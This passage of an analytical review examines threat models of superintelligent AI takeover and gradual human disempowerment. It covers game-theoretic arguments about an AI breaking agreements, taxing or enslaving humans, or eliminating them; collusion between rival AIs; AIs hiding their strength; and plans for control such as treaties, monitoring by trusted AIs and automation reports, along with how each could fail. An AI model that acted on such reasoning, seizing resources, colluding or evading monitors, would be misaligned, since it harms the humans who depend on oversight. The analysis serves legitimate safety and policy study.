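The argument from comparative advantage also compares trade only with leaving each other alone, but the AI could instead take what humans have. A repairer might earn the AI 3 a day while living on land that a robot could use to earn it 4. The AI gains more by trading with her than by ignoring her, but it gains most by taking her land. In the formula, MIRI's point about horses is the case where c is 3 and p is 4.

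Trade could even produce this situation, because an AI paid in factories would depend less on humans after each contract, which would raise p. People could instead pay only in things the AI uses up, such as electricity, and keep the power stations. But they would have to refuse better offers from the AI for many years, and they could lose influence even if no one broke an agreement.

Salib and Goldstein also mention a "dead hand" system, which would destroy resources the AI wanted if the AI seized power. The name comes from a Russian system for launching nuclear missiles if the country's leaders are dead. A dead hand would reduce d, but a superintelligence might disable it before attacking, and a false alarm could destroy resources that humans need too.

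### A superintelligence that takes less than everything

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers AIs that no court can restrain. Thompson, an economist, imagines a superintelligence that wants zinc to make paperclips and places no value on human welfare. Humans own the zinc. Their position gets worse in each of his four cases:

| Case | What restrains the AI | What it does |
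|---|---|---|
| Humans can punish theft, and find it worth the cost | The penalty | Buys the zinc |
| Humans cannot punish it but can flee to a rival AI | Losing the people who produce zinc | Steals some of it |
| Humans can neither punish it nor flee | People producing less in future | Taxes them |
| The AI has only one chance to steal | People producing only what they need to live | Pays in advance |

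In the second and third cases, the AI's choice follows the formula above. If stealing everything brings 5 today and 1 in each later round, while a moderate tax brings 3 in every round, the AI will choose the tax if δ is at least 0.5. Thompson takes the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who settles in one place has reason to leave his victims enough to keep producing.

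Neither case involves an agreement, because the AI never pays for the zinc. Thompson accepts that humans fare worse in each successive case, and adds that the AI might own them as slaves and give them as much food, healthcare and education as increased their output. Humans would avoid extinction, but the AI would look after them for what they produced, as a dairy farmer looks after cows.

The last case comes closer to a bargain. It draws on Peter Leeson's study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If people have nothing worth stealing, the AI has to pay them first and wait for the zinc. If the zinc is worth 4 to the AI on delivery and its best alternative is worth 3 now, it will pay as long as it values a gain on the delivery date at least three-quarters as much as the same gain now.

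This bargain protects humans less than it appears to. Thompson's game ends when humans deliver the zinc, so the AI has no chance to take its payment back. If the game continued, the AI could take back land, though not medicine that people had already swallowed. The AI in the game also cannot force people to work, although Thompson's remarks about slavery imply that a strong enough AI could. Even if people refuse to mine zinc, they cannot stop an AI with robots from mining it.

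Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things to go wrong together: humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot escape it, and it does not care about the future. His argument also depends on the AI wanting what humans produce, which he supports by appealing to comparative advantage. He briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people by accident, for example through pollution, and suggests that they might bribe it to stop. But it is hard to see what people could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

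Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because a digital mind can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers hope that training AIs to care only about the near future would make them less likely to seek power, but he warns that it could make a powerful AI more predatory. His warning holds if the AI does better with humans than without them, but patience makes the AI more dangerous if it does better without them. For example, if each round is worth 3 to the AI with humans (c) and 3.1 without them (p), and its discount factor (δ) is 0.99, it would accept a one-off loss of up to 6.9, more than two rounds' worth of cooperation, to eliminate humans permanently, whereas an impatient AI would not think the war worth fighting.

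### Whether rival AIs would collude

Humans benefit from a choice of AI rulers only if the rulers compete for them. Suppose two competing AIs each take 2 a round from their human producers. If each agreed to turn away people who fled from the other, each could take 4 a round. An AI that cheated by admitting them might gain 7 once and would then go back to 2 a round. By the formula, the agreement holds if δ is at least (7 − 4) ÷ (7 − 2), or 0.6. An AI with a δ of 0.8 would be patient enough to collude, so the patience that protects humans from outright theft also helps AIs collude against them.

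Even simple programs can learn to coordinate with each other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, and to punish any program that cut its price. Copies of one advanced AI would probably coordinate more easily. Salib and Goldstein think such copies might act as a single player because they have the same goals.

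AIs with different goals would also face a commitment problem, because one that was improving faster than the others could not credibly promise to share power with them. This might prevent the AIs from colluding, but it could also make them fear losing their territory. An AI that expects a rival to conquer it next year would do better to take everything now than to leave anything for later. Competition protects humans only if the AIs are real rivals and each is confident of keeping what it has.

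Thompson recognises that humans would lose the chance to escape if the AIs colluded. Humans would then depend on the AIs' interest in future human output, so they would again need something to sell.

### A simulation of coexistence

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, argues that humans and AI can benefit each other in a stable way under suitable governance. In the paper's simulation, the coexistence index is high when human viability, AI development and governance are all high and conflict stays low.

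| Governance | Coexistence index | Domination index | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| None | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Too much | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

Much of this result follows from the equations' assumptions that humans and AI benefit each other and that governance reduces conflict. The index also counts governance and AI development as parts of coexistence, so a world scores lower by definition if it lacks governance or if its rules hold AI back. In the mathematical theory behind the simulation, Chakraborty defines society as always changing in the direction that raises its coexistence score fastest, then proves that the score never falls, which follows directly from that definition.

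The simulation cannot show whether a stronger AI would keep an agreement, because no AI in it decides whether to keep a promise or hides its strength. Chakraborty acknowledges that the model leaves out more complex strategic behaviour and hidden information, and that it does not measure any real society.

Chakraborty ran the simulation from 1,225 starting points, each combining a level of AI development with a level of governance. Of these, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state in which neither side benefited much. These percentages depend on which starting points the simulation covers, so they are not probabilities. Domination occurred mostly where AI was highly developed at the start, even though the equations favour mutual benefit. The initial level of governance mattered less.

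### Agreements held by interest and by values

If an AI keeps an agreement out of self-interest, people can rely on it without knowing whether the AI is kind. They need to know what the AI wants and how well it could do without them. That may be easier to find out, although an AI could hide its motives or a factory that made it less dependent on humans. But such an agreement lasts only while humans remain useful or dangerous to the AI. An agreement based on the AI's values could last longer, because the AI would want to keep it even after it no longer needed humans.

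Some values would make an AI more likely to keep an agreement than others. Suppose c is 3, d is 5 and p is 4, so that the AI would do better without humans. An AI that merely disliked breaking promises would keep the agreement only if breaking it felt at least as bad as losing 11 units when δ is 0.9, or 101 units when δ is 0.99. A more patient AI needs a stronger dislike because it gives more weight to the future years in which it would do better alone.

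If the AI cared about people's welfare, it would lose something in every round after harming them. Suppose their welfare under the agreement were worth an extra 1.5 a round to the AI, and a breach would destroy that welfare. Keeping the agreement would then be worth 4.5 a round, and the AI would cooperate if δ were at least 0.5. If their welfare were worth an extra 2 a round, the AI would never gain by breaking the agreement. Modest but lasting concern for people can therefore do more to keep an AI cooperating than a strong dislike of breaking promises. An AI might also treat a promise as binding without weighing it against anything else, as some people do.

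The AI's values could also solve the commitment problem. In the 100-unit example, the AI expects 24 units a year if humans attack and 40 if they believe its promise. While it is still weaker, it would therefore gain by changing itself so that it will want to keep the promise later. Once changed, it would have a reason to protect its new values, as Omohundro argued. But humans would have to confirm that the change was real, which brings back the problem of verification.

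An agreement that the AI kept out of self-interest could give people time to work on that problem. If humans kept control of chip factories and power stations for 30 years, the AI would have a reason to cooperate while researchers learned to examine its values. The plan depends on p staying low until the researchers succeed. If p rose first, humans would have to rely on the conscience of an AI that no longer needed them. The Sioux were in that position when the US Supreme Court upheld their claim to compensation for the Black Hills in 1980, 103 years after Congress had taken the land. The award came to more than $100 million but did not include the hills, and the Sioux have refused it.

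## Whether competition would erode human authority, and plans to prevent it

People could lose their authority even if every AI obeyed its owner and kept its promises. Firms and governments might find that they did better by leaving decisions to AI, and hand over more of them until people decided very little.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue roughly as follows:

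1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, shop and protest, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
2. AI will increasingly do that work and thinking better or more cheaply.
3. As these systems come to need people less, people will lose influence over them.
4. Losses in one system will speed up losses in the others.
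5. Therefore people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if each AI does what its owner asks.

Firms make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because employers value their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of output goes to labour. If machines did the work, less money would reach workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. High pay would not prove that people were keeping their influence. In the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks and collapse before machines take over the last.

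States also depend on taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate, as workers and soldiers can in Alexander's argument for an AI army loyal to democracy. Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax a year, 80 of them from people's work. A general strike would cost it 80% of its revenue. If taxes on AI-run firms then add 900 units, the same strike would cost it only 8%. The government would have much less reason to listen to the strikers, even though they are no poorer than before.

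Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live off oil and can afford to ignore their citizens. The evidence on whether oil weakens democracy is mixed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries as far back as 1800 and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive large oil revenues. But Norway still needs people to drill the oil, run the ministries and serve in the army, and a government that relied on AI might not.

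Culture has depended on people too. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, which has limited how harmful beliefs can become. If AIs wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and people could later prompt other companies' models to behave like Sydney. This part of the argument is the most speculative, since Sydney did little harm and people still choose much of what they read.

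Attempts to repair one loss can make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income. This replaces lost wages, but people now depend on the government for their living, while it no longer depends on their work. A later government could threaten to stop paying people who protest.

In the milder version of this future, people grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks. In the harsher one, AIs outbid them for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. Andrew Critch, a researcher quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, personally estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control in a way that leads to its extinction. Extinction would require not only that people lose influence, but also that no human or AI who still had power cared enough about them to feed them.

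### Firms that stop asking people

Dean Ball's essay for OpenAI explains why firms might begin this process without meaning any harm. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than any human team, even one using AI. If managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong reason to stop them from intervening. Each decision can make sense for the company that makes it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, adds in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that AI-run companies would be easier to manage, because AIs do not need the same motivation or pay as people. He thinks the same pressure might affect armies and governments.

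Competition can erode human authority even if most owners refuse to hand their firms over to AI. Suppose firms that keep people in charge grow by 10% a year, while firms that leave everything to AI grow by 30%. If the automated firms start with 1% of the economy, they will make up half of it after about 28 years and 90% after about 41. The cautious owners can keep people in charge throughout, but their firms will become a small part of the economy.

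The calculation assumes that human oversight lowers a firm's annual growth by 20 percentage points. If it lowered growth by only one point, so that the automated firms grew by 11% a year, they would need about 500 years to reach half. Oversight might even pay for itself by catching expensive mistakes. The argument is therefore strongest where AI is much faster than people and reliable enough that human checks rarely find mistakes.

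### Owners, voters and slow procedures

One objection is that people would still own the firms. A shareholder keeps a share of the profits and a vote on who runs the company, even if she understands little of its work. But ownership is very unequal, and most people own too few shares to live on. Ownership also doesn't guarantee lasting power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

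People can keep political power after they stop being economically productive, at least while others maintain the system. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. But the workers who support pensioners expect to retire one day, and many have retired parents. AIs that did all the work would have no such reason to respect the arrangement.

The law has also long protected slow human procedures. Many courts still use juries, which may take days to reach a verdict. New Jersey has forbidden drivers to pump their own petrol since 1949. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

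Such rules last best when competitors cannot escape them. Every petrol station in New Jersey has to employ attendants, so none loses business to a self-service rival across the street. But shipowners can avoid strict rules by registering their vessels in Panama or Liberia, and an AI firm could likewise move its computing abroad. National law can therefore protect human judgement fairly well in courts, hospitals and local government. It is less effective in international trade and war, where a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that does not.

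Voters would also have to turn their wishes into law. After the American elections of November 2026, Wiblin reported in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. The Democrats won 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House of Representatives. Donald Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives would have to join them.

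Social Europe's *The Five Stages of AI Grief* argues in general terms that employers, professions and governments can all shape what AI does, but that its immediate benefits will tempt them to abandon the limits they set. The objections therefore show that erosion is not inevitable, but not that people will prevent it. The more firms and governments give up by following a rule, the more they gain by evading or repealing it.

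### How much people have delegated so far

AI companies are a good place to look for early signs of delegation, because they can use their newest models before anyone else. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic did the measurement itself and used its own models to rate the work, which might have overstated Claude's role. But that bias would have had to grow very quickly to explain the whole increase.

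METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving, with access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain too.

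These results call for caution, partly because the tests cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress on other kinds of work, and because progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

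AI can speed up research without reducing human authority. A scientist who finishes two days' work in one can still decide what to study next. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advanced mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous AI contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

Forecasters disagree about how soon this could happen. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, published the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI is now speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which puts it five months ahead of that scenario. They expect that by sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones, though it might still do better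 with both.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find fast progress in skills relevant to AI research, but warn that these skills are becoming harder to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam points to data from inside OpenAI and Google in which AI manages much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest, because real work is messier than a test. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so he and METR may both be right about the companies they studied. If Anthropic's experience is typical, people have less time to decide which kinds of authority to keep.

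### Plans to keep people in charge

Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and giving people AI delegates that can keep up with machine-speed negotiations. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Others have since proposed more detailed plans, though not all of them address that problem.

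| Plan | What it would do | Who would enforce it | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Slow AI by treaty, then hand over power in stages | The United States and China, by inspecting each other's data centres | Hidden chips, cheaper training or a government that withdraws |
| Nora Ammann's coalitions | Make it cheap for people and AIs to reach agreements and check them | The members, with the help of tamper-resistant hardware | One member that grows far stronger than the rest |
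| Fixed-term guardian | Let an AI keep the peace until a set date | A world government on paper, the guardian in practice | A guardian that stays, or people who can no longer replace it |
| Boaz Barak's monitoring | Use trusted AIs to watch and outpace dangerous ones | AI companies, or governments if they limit the pace | Progress too fast for people to check the monitors |
| Apollo Research's reports | Tell governments how much AI research runs without people | Governments | Officials who cannot check the reports or act on them |

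### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026, as a description of what it would like to happen up to 2040, not as a forecast. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the treaty at its centre in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The plan has five stages:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They trace the chips that already exist. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
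3. They move these chips to licensed data centres, where inspectors and monitoring equipment from both sides can see what the chips are doing.
4. They hold AI near the level of top human experts through the 2030s while researchers work on safety.
5. Once researchers have shown that the AIs are safe, people hand over infrastructure and the military to them.

The two countries would not have to trust each other, because each could see almost all of the other's chips. China would have a reason to join, since it is behind in the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The scenario's weaker assumption is that the United States makes only good choices, while other countries can cheat whenever that serves them. In reality, a president could withdraw from the treaty, or Congress could refuse to pay for the inspections.

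Hidden chips are a slower danger. Suppose China had two million advanced chips and hid 1.5% of them, or 30,000. The head of the Chinese company DeepSeek told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. A secret project with 30,000 would fall far short, but if better methods halved the number needed each year, it would have enough in under three years. The AI Futures Project thinks a secret project would take more than a decade to start an uncontrolled cycle of self-improvement, which is much harder than matching today's best models. Both estimates depend on how quickly better methods reduce the number of chips needed for training, and the treaty would have to slow that progress as well.

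The limit on capabilities would also do little by itself to stop gradual disempowerment. An AI could replace an accountant, a judge or a soldier without being superintelligent. If it matched the best human experts at a fraction of their cost, firms would still have the reasons Ball gives for letting it make their decisions, and they could do so for ten years before the last stage began. Plan A would need separate laws to keep people in charge of ordinary institutions during that time.

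Whether the plan is a middle path depends on which kind of handover is meant. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes a "trust handoff", after which AIs could plausibly take over the world if they tried, from a "decision handoff", after which AIs in practice steer society, even if people could still overrule them. AIs that ran the military would have the power to take over. Elected governments might keep setting policy, but they could enforce it only as long as the AIs obeyed.

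Plan A is therefore a middle path through the 2030s and a delayed handover after that. The delay would still be very valuable, because it would give researchers time to learn how to verify an AI's goals, and people could refuse to complete the handover. But refusing would be difficult, because the treaty that allowed them to wait might be close to failing by then. Alexander wants the two countries to get what they want from the treaty within a decade or two, because treaties collapse, hidden projects advance and chips improve.

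Some supporters of handover hope that people could get their authority back. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that if AIs concluded that the handover had been a mistake by human standards, they might return decisions to people. Benevolent AIs might well do this, but it would be up to them whether to do so.

### Ammann's coalitions

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, hopes to avoid both a single ruler and a race that destroys everything people value. Many agreements that would benefit everyone never happen because they are too expensive to negotiate and check. For example, a rule against overfishing might be worth £50 to each of 1,000 families, but they would do without it if each had to spend £80 worth of time agreeing the details and watching for cheats. If AIs representing the families could do this work for £5 a family, each would gain £45.

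Ammann wants people and AIs to use such savings to form coalitions that invest in security and prosperity. As a coalition grew richer, more people and AIs would want to join it, and as it grew safer, fewer would want to attack it. She assumes that AI will improve gradually for at least several more years and that nobody will dominate during that time. She accepts that her sketch could fail if progress is faster or if one party gains a decisive advantage.

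The sketch also depends on how the gains are divided. Ammann suggests that unequal starting positions may be acceptable if everyone's resources keep growing. If Alice has 2 units, Bob has 1 and both double every year, Bob always reaches Alice's level a year after she does. But if people and AIs start with equal resources, and people's double every year while AIs' double every six months, then after five years people would be 32 times richer but own only 3% of the total. That would be a large gain where total resources matter most, as with medicine or housing, but it would be the milder kind of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe where one party's share matters more, as with land, votes or influence over the coalition's rules.

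### A guardian with a fixed term

A participant in an online discussion proposed making an AI the guardian of the world for a limited term, as one branch of a new world government. When the term ended, people could keep the AI, choose a different model or abolish the post. They would not have that choice under Goertzel's AI Nanny. Supporters of the guardian would use an AI that did not keep learning, so that power could not corrupt it.

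The Roman Republic used a similar device, giving dictators sweeping powers in an emergency, usually for no more than six months. Most dictators stepped down. The arrangement worked while other Romans could raise an army against a dictator who refused to, and it ended when Julius Caesar, who had defeated all his rivals, became dictator for life in 44 BC. A guardian strong enough to prevent anyone from building dangerous weapons would also have no rivals, so its makers would have to be certain that it would want to give up its power.

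People would also have to be able to take over. A reply to *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* warns that people's ability to make decisions would fade unnoticed after a handover, because they could keep writing competent-sounding reviews of AI decisions long after losing it. A guardian that controlled only the most dangerous weapons and left people to run everything else would reduce this problem.

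### Barak's AI monitors

Barak hopes that if aligned AIs monitor misaligned ones and stay ahead of them, no misaligned AI will become strong enough to endanger the world. He thinks that on the present path people would soon lose control, so the plan also requires better safety methods or slower progress.

The speed of AI progress matters because people have to check the AIs that monitor other AIs. Suppose developers release a new generation every year and people need six months to examine each one. If progress doubles in speed, a new generation arrives every six months and people can only just keep up. If it triples, one arrives every four months, and AIs that nobody has examined will soon be monitoring others. People could use AI to do the checking too, but they would then have to trust that AI.

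A company that slowed down to finish its checks would fall behind competitors that skipped theirs, so the plan needs the speed limit that Barak does not know how to enforce. A government could enforce a limit on the companies under its control, but a worldwide limit would need inspections like those in Plan A.

### Apollo's reports on automation

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AIs deceive their users, defined AI handoff in its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) as the process by which humans give AI systems significant decision-making power. It has since called for reports to the government on how much AI development runs without people, so that governments can find out how much handoff is already happening.

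There is a strong case for such reports because outsiders see only the models that companies release. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not accelerated, apart from one jump. Anthropic's unreleased models make the acceleration clearer. Anthropic voluntarily let METR see its data, then removed much of the evidence from the published version. A legal duty to report could give officials the full figures without revealing them to competitors.

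Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) wrote *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* in response to over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies who had asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they propose that the government first collect information and define thresholds for severe risk. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so they recommend preparing for it before deciding whether to do it.

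Reports are useful only if someone can check them and act on the results. The American centre that tests AI has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would let the government suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, Transformer reports. But gradual disempowerment might never produce an imminent catastrophe, so officials could see it in the reports and still have no legal power to stop it.

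### Mowshowitz's claim

The plans above give considerable support to Mowshowitz's December 2026 claim that the only good alternative to handover is not building superintelligence. Plan A ends in a handover, and the guardian is a handover with an end date. Barak's plan needs a speed limit, Ammann's fails if one party becomes dominant, and Apollo's reports would warn people about the problem without solving it.

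*What Success Might Look Like* replies by imagining a woman, Alice, whose company operates in an economy full of superintelligences. She cannot follow the details of its research, but an AI, Bob, looks after her and carries out her plans, and she remains meaningfully in control. If Bob told her the truth and always obeyed, Alice could take back any decision, so she would not have handed over her authority. But a rival company that did not wait for its owner would move faster. To protect Alice, every country would have to make every company wait, which would take the same kind of enforcement as the other plans. People who owned no company would also need some other source of influence.

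A better answer is to make fuller use of Mowshowitz's own exception. A world without superintelligence could still have very capable AI that advised governments, designed medicines and managed fisheries, as long as people could switch it off and do without it. MIRI's halt and the fourth stage of Plan A would both allow some version of this. People could keep this form of shared governance for as long as they were able to enforce the limit on AI and pass laws against the slower loss of influence that even limited AI would cause.

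Even if such a world would also be unstable, as Mowshowitz could reply, it could still be worth having. Suppose that a handover today has a 20% chance of ending in disaster and that research reduces this risk by a tenth each year, to about 7% after ten years. If the limit has a 1% chance of collapsing disastrously each year, people who wait ten years and then hand over have about an 84% chance of a good result, compared with 80% if they hand over now. At 3% a year, their chance falls to about 69%, and waiting is a mistake. The two options are equally good at about 1.5% a year.

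The more dangerous a handover today would be, the more instability people should tolerate. If it has a 50% chance of disaster, waiting ten years is better as long as the yearly risk of collapse is below about 4.9%. Arms control history is only a rough guide to that risk. Alexander notes that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, while the US-Russian START treaties limited nuclear weapons for about three decades. One collapse in 30 years suggests a yearly risk of about 3%, which would be acceptable if a handover has a 50% chance of disaster but too high in the first case, where a handover is less dangerous.
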